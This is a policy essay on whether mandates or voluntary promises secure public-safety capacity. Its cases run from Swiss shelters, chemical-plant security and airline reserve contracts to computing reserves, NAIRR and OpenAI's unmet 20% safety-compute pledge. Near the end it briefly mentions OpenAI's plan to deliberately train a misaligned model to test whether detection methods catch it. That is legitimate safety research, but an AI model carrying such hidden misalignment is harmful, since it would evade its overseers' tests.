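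The Swiss mandate has produced much better coverage, but it hasn't prevented neglect. Some shelters are more than 40 years old, and their ventilation units and filters have reached the end of their lives. The defence ministry, VBS, knew that many shelters would need renewal. In *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), it complained that many cantons (the Swiss equivalent of states) had nevertheless charged builders less than the law allowed and spent some of the money on other things. The cantons' funds held about CHF 880 million at the end of 2022, or roughly CHF 100 per shelter place.

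The government has responded by tightening the rules. According to BABS's *Faktenblatt Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025), extensions and conversions now count as new buildings, and authorities must put beds and toilets in public shelters that lack them. The fee had been between CHF 400 and CHF 800 since 2012, well below the cost of building a shelter place. The homeowners' association wanted it set between CHF 465 and CHF 930 instead of at CHF 1,400.

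Swissinfo reported that the authorities would like to phase out the roughly 100,000 shelters that serve single homes, because refitting them costs more than it is worth and nobody makes their ventilation units any more.

### What happened when a mandate lapsed

Comparing the years before and after a disaster usually makes the law that followed look more effective than it was. Legislators tend to act after an exceptionally bad year, and the next few years would probably have been better anyway. Companies may also take more care after a disaster, before any new rule applies to them. The evidence of earlier neglect is skewed too, because after a blackout, investigators search for violations that nobody would have looked for in a quiet year, while voluntary schemes that work attract no inquiry.

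The lapse of the American chemical-security law avoids some of these problems because it did not follow a change in plant safety. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required companies to report their stocks of certain dangerous chemicals, and required high-risk sites to follow security plans. The House passed a bill to renew the programme, but opposition in the Senate blocked it on 26 July 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*. The programme's authority expired two days later, releasing about 3,300 high-risk facilities from their obligations.

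CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that ran the programme, had to stop its compulsory inspections at once. It had carried out an average of 160 a month and found security gaps during more than a third of them, according to its *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. It also stopped checking staff with access to dangerous chemicals for links to terrorism, after screening about 9,000 names a month. Within six months the agency had missed more than 900 inspections, and an official told the trade publication 3E that the interruption had put it closer to a year behind its targets.

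After the lapse, CISA's roughly 100 chemical inspectors turned to ChemLock, a voluntary service that remained in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. They could still assess a site and advise its owner, but only if the owner asked them to. This is a serious weakness, because a company that neglects security is unlikely to invite someone to look for faults.

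It's less clear what happened to security inside the plants. CISA urged owners to keep their protections but could no longer require or check this. Companies that expected Congress to restore the law had good reason to keep their fences and cameras. Some also answered to Responsible Care, the industry's own safety programme, or to international chemical-weapons inspectors. CISA estimated that hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed, but it based that figure on the rate at which it used to find them, and it had an interest in getting the programme back.

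Much of the industry wanted the mandate back too. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reported that the Society of Chemical Manufacturers and Affiliates had urged senators to pass the renewal quickly. CFATS let companies have their staff checked against the government's terrorist screening database, which they couldn't do themselves. Companies that had already paid for security may also have preferred a rule that made their competitors pay for it.

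CFATS, the compulsory programme, had still not returned by January 2026, and ChemLock, its voluntary substitute, was also in doubt. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, reported that the administration's budget for that fiscal year would eliminate ChemLock. The blog's author had hoped that ChemLock would take over the work of CFATS and had proposed incentives for companies to join. He still expected Congress to include some money for chemical security in that year's spending.

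At the old rate, inspectors would have made about 4,600 compulsory visits between the lapse and January 2026. If they had still found problems on a third of those visits, that would be more than 1,500 visits. The number might have been lower, since inspectors should find fewer gaps when they return to the same sites.

### Four mechanisms behind the failures

An owner who has accepted a safety task still has to decide, year after year, whether to do it properly. Let *c* be the yearly cost of doing so and *L* the average yearly loss that it prevents. Let *s* be the share of that loss that would fall on the owner, *p* the chance that an inspector catches a breach, and *F* the penalty. An owner who cares only about money does the work if

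*c* < *sL* + *pF*.

**Free-riding** occurs when *s* is small, because an owner who neglects a task saves money while other people bear most of the risk. Suppose a power company could prevent an average of $40 million a year in blackout losses by spending $5 million a year on trimming trees. If the company would bear only 5% of those losses, trimming saves it just $2 million, so it is better off not trimming. A penalty of $10 million with a 50% chance of detection adds an expected $5 million to the right-hand side, which makes trimming cheaper than neglect. For a landlord with a shelter, *s* was even smaller, since a licence mostly protected strangers.

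**A lack of checks** makes *p* close to zero, so the size of the penalty hardly matters. TSA could not have enforced a mandate before 2021 with the one qualified inspector it had in 2014. In the American shelter programme, local officials were supposed to inspect stocked shelters. Eight Massachusetts communities had promised in writing to do so, but directors in five of them told federal auditors that they didn't inspect routinely. Paperwork was no more reliable than inspections. Of 412 local emergency plans that Staats reviewed in California, 327 were copies of a model plan.

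Inspections can miss faulty equipment. VBS concedes that a Swiss inspector can't tell by looking at a sealed gas filter whether it would work in an attack. The new Swiss rules therefore require owners to replace such parts after 40 years, even if they look intact. A filter's age is only a rough guide to its condition, but an inspector can verify its age. Some sensors that researchers have proposed for data centres might need a similar rule if nobody could test them without interrupting the computers they monitor.

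**Decay of upkeep** can set in even when an owner or agency begins in good faith, because the cost *c* recurs every year while people's sense of *L* fades when nothing happens. The American shelter programme shows how much depends on a maintenance budget. Nobody was paid to look after the food, and it went rancid. Over the same period, federal money paid for the inspection, repair and calibration of the radiation detectors the programme had distributed, and samples in 1974 and 1975 found them in excellent working order.

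**One weak site can endanger everyone** when the parts of a system depend on each other. Suppose a grid has 50 companies and each has a 98% chance of following a critical rule. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 50 follow it is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%. If each company is 99.9% reliable, the chance rises to 95%. Voluntary schemes rarely get such consistency, because the least careful companies are the most likely to stay out.

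Shelters, like weather reports from merchant ships, stayed useful when some owners refused, and the government could have made up for refusals by paying other owners. But extra tree-trimming by one utility doesn't make up for its neighbour's neglect. Like utilities, AI developers trying to keep a dangerous model from thieves depend on one another, since a thief needs to find only one company with poor security.

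## Can owners be paid to stand ready for an emergency?

Since the early 1950s, American airlines have promised to fly for the military in emergencies and received government business in return. This standby contract, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, covers expensive aircraft, including wide-body airliners that cost more than $100 million new even in the early 1990s. Federal officials have since proposed a similar reserve of computers.

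### What the airlines promise and what they get

At the start of the Korean War, the US military had too few transport aircraft and lost time negotiating contracts with airlines. In 1951, President Truman ordered officials to have a plan ready for the next emergency.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, an airline that joins the programme's international part must commit at least 40% of its suitable aircraft and keep four cockpit crews for each one. As of August 2021, 24 airlines had committed 450 aircraft. These aircraft fly commercial routes until the military calls them up. The airline then continues to operate and maintain them, while the military decides where they go and what they carry. Military inspectors examine an airline's aircraft, training and maintenance before it gets a contract, and officials review its safety and finances every six months.

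The military can call up the fleet in three stages. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war and Stage III for national mobilisation. Airlines have 24, 48 or 72 hours to get their aircraft ready, depending on the stage.

Calling up aircraft in stages also protects the airlines. In July 1990, Stage I contained 38 aircraft, Stage II brought the total to 187 and Stage III to 506. *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (Chenoweth, 1993), a study for the research institute RAND, explains that Stage I took only a few aircraft from any one airline, so no company would lose much more business than its rivals. Stage III would have badly disrupted normal services.

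In return, airlines get a share of the military's peacetime transport contracts, with bigger shares for those that commit more useful aircraft. This business was worth $536 million in fiscal year 1990, of which the military had guaranteed $209 million in advance. The government needs these flights anyway, so the reward costs it little extra. It pays separately for any emergency flights it uses, at rates set beforehand, according to GAO's *Military Airlift* (1992). If fully used, the fleet could supply more than 90% of the Air Force's passenger capacity and more than 30% of its cargo capacity, without the expense of maintaining so many military aircraft in peacetime.

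The military doesn't allow an airline to commit its entire fleet, because it doesn't want airlines to become too dependent on government work.

The reward of peacetime business loses value when the military has less to transport. After the Cold War, officials expected that business to shrink to $320 million by 1995. The reward can also fail to attract some of the intended owners. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2002) found that the Air Force used Boeing 747s for almost all its peacetime cargo missions, which gave airlines with other cargo aircraft less reason to join.

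Chenoweth described several rewards that wouldn't require more military flights. The government could give participating airlines landing rights at military airfields or help them gain access to foreign routes. Some airlines suggested that Air Force planes carry commercial cargo during the Christmas rush. The Air Force disliked this idea because it thought the flights would need a subsidy and add flying hours to ageing aircraft.

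### The call-ups of 1990, 2003 and 2021

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the United States began moving troops to Saudi Arabia. The military first asked airlines to volunteer aircraft, and they offered between 6 and 10 passenger planes and about 10 to 15 cargo planes. Within days the military needed far more, and commercial insurance for flights to the Gulf was becoming too expensive.

On 17 August the military activated Stage I for the first time, which gave it 17 passenger and 21 cargo aircraft in addition to those volunteered. It activated Stage II in January 1991, minutes after the air war began, and could then call on 77 long-range passenger aircraft and 39 cargo aircraft. At first it needed only the cargo aircraft from Stage II, but it used the extra passenger aircraft to bring troops home after the war.

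Airlines carried more than 60% of the troops and about a quarter of the cargo that travelled by air. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990*, they flew 5,460 missions at a cost of $1.4 billion, or about $256,000 per mission. The call-up ended in May 1991, after nine months.

In 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the military called up 47 passenger aircraft under Stage I. The Defense Department also authorised a call-up of 31 cargo aircraft, but at first it didn't need them because military transports and volunteered commercial freighters were meeting demand, as FlightGlobal reported at the time. The military therefore still used volunteers, and could fall back on the contract if too few airlines volunteered.

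The third activation, also Stage I, came in August 2021 during the evacuation of Afghanistan, as described in The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is And Why It’s Been Activated*. The Pentagon called on 18 aircraft from six airlines, 4% of the fleet. They carried evacuees onward from temporary havens and staging bases, while the military flew the more dangerous missions into Kabul.

### Why airlines were reluctant

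The airlines fulfilled their contracts in 1990 but had several complaints, including one about insurance. When the call-up began, many commercial insurers cancelled their policies immediately, and others gave only short notice. The government had two insurance programmes to fill the gap, but separate agencies ran them and neither started automatically with a call-up. Even together, they left some parts of some journeys uncovered. Several airlines told Chenoweth that this was why they hadn't volunteered more aircraft before the call-up.

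Airlines also lost money while their aircraft waited for cargo, even if the military had caused the delay, because the government paid only for completed missions. A review by LMI, a logistics research institute, found that calling up a whole stage was a problem for both sides. The military didn't necessarily need every aircraft in the stage, and airlines couldn't always make full use of the aircraft it had called up.

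After the war, the military's new contract guaranteed payment for eight hours a day for each activated aircraft, for up to 30 days, whether or not it flew. Later terms guaranteed at least 12 hours of use a day, according to Air Mobility Command, which runs the programme.

Airlines also worried about losing customers. When the military asked in late 1990 how they would react to a Stage II call-up, they wanted a delay because they needed their cargo aircraft for the Christmas season. The military waited until January. Some of the people Chenoweth interviewed thought the airlines' lobbying had contributed to the delay, but the military maintained that it hadn't needed the extra aircraft sooner.

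Chenoweth describes fears of losing market share rather than measured losses. The effect of the call-up would have been difficult to isolate, since the Gulf crisis also raised fuel prices and reduced air travel. Some critics thought the airlines had made excessive profits from the war, which the airlines denied.

The airlines shared the burden unevenly. Three airlines flew about a quarter of the missions and twelve flew about three-quarters. Federal Express flew 560 missions, while Delta, a much larger passenger airline, flew 26.

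Chenoweth feared that airlines would commit fewer aircraft now that they knew a call-up could really happen. After the war, the fleet shrank only from 506 aircraft to 476 by July 1993. It grew to 553 by June 2014, according to an earlier U.S. Air Force fact sheet, then fell to 450 in 2021. These totals also depend on which aircraft airlines own and how many the military wants, so they are only a rough measure of willingness. Still, they show that a nine-month call-up didn't drive most owners away.

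### A reserve of computers

The owners who lent supercomputer time to COVID-19 researchers in 2020 had to improvise the arrangements, and some of that time was taken from other scientific projects. In October 2021, *National Strategic Computing Reserve*, a report by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, proposed a permanent programme and compared it to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet.

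Between emergencies, a programme office would recruit owners of computers, software and data, sign agreements with them, write rules for starting and ending a call-up, and run at least one exercise a year. In a crisis, it would review researchers' proposals and match the best ones to suitable machines. Afterwards, it would help the owners return to normal. A separate federal body would approve call-ups.

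The agreements with members could include three kinds of terms:

- The government could pay for extra capacity or reimburse members for the resources they supply.
- Members would agree to make computers and support staff available urgently.
- Members would receive incentives for taking part when there is no emergency.

The council explained how this might work for computing centres that already receive federal money. When a centre bought a new system, the government would pay to make it larger than the centre needed. As with the airlines, the centre could use the extra capacity for its own work in normal times. In return, it would hand over a much larger fraction of the system in an emergency.

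The council put the running costs at $4 million a year, half for the office and half for the software linking the computers. The capacity itself would cost much more, about 20% of what an agency spends on computing. An agency with a computing budget of $300 million a year would need another $60 million.

The council was much vaguer about commercial cloud companies, suggesting only that the government explore ways to reimburse them. This is a serious gap, because private companies own most AI accelerators. The government had earlier asked for ideas and received only seven responses, none from a major cloud company in its own name. The computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise argued in its response that members shouldn't be able to opt out during a call-up if they had something the reserve needed. That rule would make the reserve more dependable but would probably discourage some owners from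 joining.

The reserve now has a pilot office but still seems far from ready. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, noted that it was "not yet an operational entity". The office helped to organise the exercise in August 2024, in which 20 experts discussed how to respond to a huge leak of liquefied natural gas and to a volcanic eruption. The participants came from government agencies, federally funded laboratories and two universities, and none came from companies.

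They hadn't settled which emergencies should activate the reserve. Some thought it should help with urgent operations, such as planning evacuation routes, but the original plan had focused on research. The biggest obstacle they identified was legal, and the technical problems seemed easier to solve. Even in a crisis, an agency can need months to get permission to share its computers, and may need action from Congress or the president.

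The pilot office's page at NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists only one later activity, a two-day workshop in March 2025. The office may have done other work since, but it has published no evidence that it signed an agreement with a commercial owner or rehearsed on real machines.

### Hospitals under contract and under decree

England tried a much more expensive arrangement during the pandemic. In March 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) booked almost all the capacity of the country's private hospitals: about 8,000 beds, nearly 1,200 ventilators and almost 20,000 staff. It agreed to cover the hospitals' costs but not pay them a profit. This cost about £400 million a month, according to press reports.

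The hospitals treated very few COVID-19 patients. The Centre for Health and the Public Interest, a think tank, calculated in 2021 that the hospitals had provided 0.08% of COVID-19 bed-days in the first year or so, an average of about eight patients a day. They had no COVID-19 patients on 39% of days.

The hospitals' defenders replied that the number of beds used by COVID-19 patients was the wrong measure. The NHS also used private hospitals for cancer treatment and other urgent operations that were risky to perform near infected patients. And in March 2020, nobody knew whether public hospitals would run out of beds, so paying for private beds that went unused was not necessarily a waste.

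That argument justifies paying for some protection, but not necessarily for this much. The NHS bought the hospitals' whole capacity, so it paid for empty beds as well as full ones. A standby contract would have let the hospitals keep treating their own patients until the NHS needed the space. But it might not have worked well, since the hospitals had to stop much of their routine surgery anyway and could have gone bankrupt while they waited.

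Spain declared a state of alarm on 14 March 2020, and a health ministry order the next day allowed regional governments to take control of private hospitals and their staff. Compulsion was faster than negotiating with every owner, and it didn't commit the state to paying for beds it never used. But the owners had no contract setting out what they would be paid or when they would get their hospitals back. In England, private hospital owners knew from the start that the NHS would cover their costs, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

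### Data centres when electricity runs short

When a power grid runs short, data-centre owners are already asked, and sometimes forced, to use less electricity, and some accept payment for doing so. Grid operators have long paid factories and other large customers to be ready to reduce their consumption, and data centres can join such schemes. In August 2025 Google announced agreements with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce or delay some of its AI work when their grids are under strain. This is easier for training a model, which can often pause for a few hours, than for a service that customers are using at that moment.

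Owners resist arrangements that they can't refuse. In August 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., suggested that large new data centres might have to let it cut their power before other customers' in a shortage. In exchange, they wouldn't pay for guaranteed generating capacity. Data-centre companies and utilities objected that this discriminated against one type of customer and went beyond PJM's powers. PJM dropped the compulsory version that autumn, and its members then failed to agree on any of the alternatives. In January 2026 PJM's board announced a plan under which new data centres would either bring their own power supply or accept earlier cuts. This gives owners a choice, although a company in a hurry to open a data centre may feel that it has little choice in practice.

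Texas has combined compulsory cuts in electricity use with paid, voluntary ones. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, applies to customers that use at least 75 megawatts, enough for a large data centre. Those connecting after the end of 2025 must install equipment that allows their consumption to be cut, whether or not they agree, when the grid is close to failing. The law also tells the grid operator, ERCOT, to create a scheme that pays large customers to reduce demand before a shortage becomes severe, with at least 24 hours' notice.

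The federal Department of Energy can also issue temporary emergency orders about electricity supply under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. During a severe winter storm in late January 2026, the department authorised several grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, to have data centres run their backup generators as a last resort. The orders lasted only days. An authorisation doesn't prove that any generator ran, and a useful response would depend on whether the site had enough fuel and staff who knew how to switch to backup power.

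These orders require less of data centres than an AI emergency might. A site running on its own generators can continue to serve its customers, but it would have to stop some of its own work to hand its accelerators to the government or shut down a dangerous model.

### When is it worth paying for readiness?

Suppose a government wants an owner to keep capacity on call. Let *h* be the yearly cost of staying ready, including staff, exercises and any equipment left idle. Let *p* be the chance of a call-up in a given year, and *C* what a call-up would cost the owner in lost business and other expenses. Let *V* be the benefit to the public of having the capacity promptly, compared with waiting for donations or issuing a hurried order. There is a price that leaves both sides better off if

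*pV* > *h* + *pC*, or equivalently *V* > *C* + *h*/*p*.

Suppose readiness costs $5 million a year and a call-up would cost the owner $40 million. If an emergency happens once in 20 years on average, the contract is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $140 million of harm per emergency. If an emergency happens once in a century on average, the threshold rises to $540 million.

The airline programme does well on this test because *h* is low. The aircraft earn money every day, and the government pays for readiness mostly by giving participating airlines contracts that it would have awarded to someone anyway. The English hospital contract was expensive because the NHS paid for everything from the first day.

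Paying owners to stand ready works best when several owners could supply the same thing and an emergency would leave no time to bargain. Donations are better when the need is small or there is plenty of time to find another donor. In August 1990 neither was true, and volunteers supplied only part of what the military needed. An order is better when only one owner has what the government needs, or when many owners would refuse any reasonable price.

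Spare accelerators fit that description, since researchers could use them to test a dangerous model or to search for software flaws before attackers found them. A standby contract is less suitable for shutting down a particular model, because only the companies running it could do that, and any of them could demand a high price or refuse to sign. Texas's approach of paying for early help and keeping a legal duty in reserve would work better in that case.

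### What an AI-safety call-up would need

The airline contract names the official who can start a call-up and limits how much each stage can take. The computing reserve still lacks an agreed trigger. An AI contract might allow a named official to request 2,000 accelerators within 24 hours after certifying that a stolen model was helping criminals attack hospitals. The company supplying the chips shouldn't make that decision, because its own model might have caused the emergency. For the same reason, the government would need contracts with several owners.

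Rehearsals would reveal promised capacity that couldn't be used. In 1990 the airline programme included airliners meant to become flying hospitals, but only one prototype of the necessary conversion kit existed when the crisis began. The military and the airlines also hadn't agreed on who would be liable for the patients or how much the flights should cost. A computing rehearsal would have to move a real job onto the owner's machines, because software that runs well on one cluster may fail on another. It would also test whether outside researchers could get accounts and security clearance in time.

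The price should cover standing ready as well as use, as the airlines' contract eventually did. It should also cover what a cloud company owes the customers whose work it interrupts, and the contract should specify who pays if a customer sues. Government business may be a weaker reward for the largest cloud companies than for a small cargo airline, so they might want an annual fee instead.

Finally, owners would want to know when they would get their machines back. The Gulf War call-up lasted nine months and then ended with little warning. Participants in the 2024 computing exercise preferred to wind down access gradually and to tell researchers from the start that it was temporary. A contract could end each call-up after 30 days unless the responsible official made a fresh decision to extend it. A cloud company could then tell displaced customers when to expect a decision, and the government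 would have to keep showing that the emergency was real.

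## When companies promised compute for safety, did it arrive?

Most compute offered for public safety has come on looser terms than a standby contract, which specifies what an owner must deliver and when. The results have varied widely. In March 2020, supercomputer owners began running outsiders' COVID-19 research within days, without signing contracts with one another. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it then held to research on controlling very advanced AI, but the team it created for this reportedly received only a small part of that share.

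### Supercomputers for COVID-19 research

IBM and other supercomputer owners started discussing a joint effort on 11 March 2020. President Trump announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium on 22 March, and its first research project began four days later. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), who helped to organise the consortium, explain in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* that the members made no formal legal agreements with each other. They accepted a simple statement of intent to provide computers and expertise free of charge, at their own risk and with no liability to one another. Dario Gil, IBM's director of research, said they had done it "without exchange of money or contracts" (Route Fifty).

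Within several months the consortium had 43 members and more than 600 petaflops of capacity (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). It had 50 active projects by 15 May, according to Department of Energy slides, and more than 115 by late 2021.

A research team got its computer time in four steps:

1. The team wrote a three-page proposal for work that could make a difference within six months. It submitted this through a website that the National Science Foundation (NSF) already used for nearly 2,000 requests a year.
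2. Scientific reviewers judged the likely benefit, the method, the team's experience, the amount of computing required and whether the work needed a supercomputer at all.
3. A committee of the computers' owners matched each recommended proposal to a machine. Researchers could ask for one they already knew.
4. The team went through the owner's usual approval process and signed its agreement, typically within a day or two.

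At the last step, each owner decided who used its machines. The consortium gave projects a fast track into its members' existing procedures but didn't direct how members used their computers, according to the Belfer Center's *Research Communities* (2020), by Jake Taylor, who organised the effort at the White House. Taylor attributed the speed to trust. His office had already worked with the main supercomputer owners on a national computing strategy, whereas a similar partnership on quantum technology had taken three years to build.

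### Who supplied the computing?

Ten of the 43 members were companies: IBM, Amazon, AMD, D. E. Shaw Research, Dell, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of the others were government laboratories, federal agencies and universities.

Nobody can say how much computing each group delivered, because the organisers had no time to connect the members' machines to a shared accounting system and so lacked data on use. The figure of 600 petaflops includes each machine's full capacity, whether its owner lent it for a week or a year. Public computers probably supplied most of the capacity at first. The initial members offered just over 300 petaflops, and Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had a peak speed of about 200.

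Companies did deliver something useful, though. Of ten notable projects Brase and colleagues describe, four ran on machines from IBM, Microsoft or Amazon, and another used both Summit and Google's cloud. Researchers at Duke University used Microsoft's cloud to simulate how several patients with different lung conditions could share a ventilator, then applied to the US Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorisation.

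### What the organisers would have done differently

Having no contracts let the consortium start quickly, but it accepted only open, publishable work because its members had no rules for protecting commercial secrets or dividing intellectual property. Brase and colleagues think this made it less useful to private companies working on treatments. They recommend preparing a simple agreement for such work before the next crisis.

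The donated time also added heavily to staff workloads and delayed other science and engineering projects, according to OODA Loop's *Inspired by COVID-19 HPC Consortium, Cabinet-level National Science and Technology Council's Blueprint*. The number of petaflops doesn't reflect this burden, much of which fell on scientists outside the consortium who normally used the machines and had not volunteered anything.

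More computing didn't always produce more medical benefit. Projects in basic research and drug discovery went fairly well, but those closest to patients were less successful. Their teams often had little experience with supercomputers, struggled to get patient data and lacked connections to hospitals. The organisers regretted not involving health agencies earlier.

The consortium still kept its promise to get researchers onto powerful machines quickly. Its request was easy for a company to accept because owners lent general-purpose capacity for an obvious emergency, revealed no secrets and could turn down a user. By contrast, an AI company that gives chips to its own safety researchers may have to take them from its next product.

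### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It described the team as the company's main research bet but added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

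The Superalignment team lasted ten months. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. For the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI held in July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests.

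The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. Several thought Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share, which suggests that the company's public promise wasn't enough to secure the compute without a powerful executive to defend it.

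According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share of compute was around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Older chips usually do less work per hour, so a share counted in chips would overstate what the researchers received.

In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. It said it had always meant this to cover safety work across the company, and that it was still keeping the commitment.

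The original announcement partly supports this, because it didn't reserve the whole 20% for one team. But it did reserve it for aligning superintelligence, and it described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts those efforts towards the 20%, it is meeting a weaker commitment than the one it made. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures that would let anyone check whether it has met either commitment.

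### Twenty per cent of what?

Many people took the promise to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023), without mentioning that the figure covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by then. A South China Morning Post headline described the project as consuming a fifth of OpenAI's compute power.

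The difference is large because OpenAI's compute was growing so fast. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, puts it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, measured by the electrical power it uses. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and that it could have meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The table compares these readings with a fifth of OpenAI's growing total, on the assumption that "secured to date" meant the 0.2 gigawatts, or 200 megawatts (MW), in use in 2023.

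| Meaning of the promise | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of OpenAI's current compute | 40 MW | 120 MW | 380 MW |
| 20% of its 2023 compute, every year | 40 MW (20% of the total) | 40 MW (6.7%) | 40 MW (2.1%) |
| 5% of its 2023 compute, every year | 10 MW (5% of the total) | 10 MW (1.7%) | 10 MW (0.5%) |

By 2025, safety research would have received 38 times as much computing capacity, measured in watts, under the most generous reading of OpenAI's promise as under the least generous. The gap in actual computation is probably wider, since newer chips do more with each watt. But OpenAI may have signed contracts by July 2023 for chips it had not yet received, which would make the promised amount larger.

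The New Yorker's figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the total it refers to. One or two per cent of the 2023 compute would be 2 to 4 MW, well short of every reading in the table. The same share of the 2024 total would be 6 to 12 MW, which might just satisfy the 5% reading. OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. It could therefore still keep the literal promise, even though it refused the team's requests and then disbanded the team.

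There is a reasonable case for giving the team less compute at first. If each accelerator needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, 40 MW would run about 29,000 accelerators, or more than 1,100 for each of the roughly 25 people on the team when it closed. They might not have been able to use that many immediately, and OpenAI planned to start with experiments and scale up later. But this doesn't explain why managers turned down requests for far smaller amounts.

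The revenue at stake may be a better explanation. Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and reports that OpenAI's revenue has risen in line with it. In 2023, annualised revenue was about $2 billion, or $10 million per megawatt, so a fifth of the company's compute (40 MW) corresponded to roughly $400 million a year. By 2025, a fifth of its compute at that time corresponded to about $4 billion a year. These are averages, and moving chips from research to safety would not reduce sales straight away, but the company could otherwise use those chips to grow.

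### A shared pool for American researchers

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and students in the United States free access to computers, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in 2024. Its *NAIRR at 2 years* reports 13 other federal agencies and 28 private-sector contributors. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of NAIRR's initial priorities, alongside healthcare and the environment, so only part of its computing goes to safety.

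Nvidia and Microsoft promised the largest gifts with a published value. Nvidia promised $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. Other companies offered much less. Anthropic promised ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model, and Intel offered technical training. FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot* noted that some donors tied their gifts to particular uses. OpenAI, for example, promised up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects.

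NSF says the pilot has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, so at least some of the promised help arrived. But NSF's list of contributions doesn't show how much of each gift the donor delivered or researchers used. Those figures are especially important for promises of "up to" a certain amount, which a company could keep even if hardly anyone claimed the credits.

Many of the pilot's computers also came from the government's existing NSF systems, according to *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The analysis estimated that the early pilot's whole pool was equivalent to about 5,000 H100 accelerators running at full capacity. Meta and Microsoft had each reportedly bought more than 150,000 H100s, 30 times as many.

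Even a generous donation is small compared with a frontier developer's own supply. Voltage Park, a cloud company, later promised NAIRR one million hours on H100s, enough to run 114 chips for a year. That could transform a university laboratory's work, but OpenAI's estimated fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 could supply the same number of chip-hours in about 35 minutes.

The chips companies offer may also be older. For larger jobs, Microsoft offered selected NAIRR projects Nvidia's A100, the predecessor to the H100. Older chips are adequate for many experiments and cost the donor less to give up, but they are less useful for testing whether a safety method still works on the largest models.

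### Credits and chips for safety researchers

Companies can give outside safety researchers computing power or credits for using their models, and the two aren't interchangeable. OpenAI's credits for NAIRR let a researcher send one of the company's models thousands of test questions, but not examine its internal calculations or retrain it from scratch. That work requires chips and a model whose weights are available.

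Nvidia's recent promise to British researchers, worth $50 million a year, is far larger than OpenAI's $1 million. If an accelerator rents for $2.50 an hour, that would buy 20 million chip-hours a year, enough to run about 2,300 accelerators continuously. It is too early to judge how much of this will reach the researchers. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a grant fund launched in 2025, offers researchers Amazon cloud credits as well as money.

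Giving money along with credits has an advantage over giving credits alone. Researchers need salaries and engineers before they can use much compute, and the COVID-19 consortium's organisers found that getting scientists onto the machines took substantial staff time. Credits are also tied to the donor's service. A team that builds its software around one company's cloud may find it expensive to leave when the free credits run out, which gives the company a commercial reason to donate.

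### Should the law require a safety share?

A company that voluntarily gives a fifth of its chips to safety has fewer left for competing with rivals that give nothing. A legal minimum would remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to contribute the same share. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers urged companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

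To enforce such a rule, a regulator would have to decide what counts as safety. OpenAI's plan for Superalignment shows how difficult this is. The company wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute, but a system that could do alignment research at that level could probably also help make models more powerful. Training a model with human feedback is also hard to classify, because it can make the model both less harmful and more attractive to customers. The plan also included deliberately training a misaligned model to see whether tests detect it, which is much easier to classify.

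Suppose a company spends 18% of its compute on training with human feedback and 2% on experiments that are clearly about safety. If the training counts as safety work, the company already meets a 20% requirement. Otherwise it has to increase its safety experiments tenfold, and might fill the quota with large experiments of little value. A fixed list of approved activities would be easier to audit but would go out of date. OpenAI expected to add new areas of research as it learned more.

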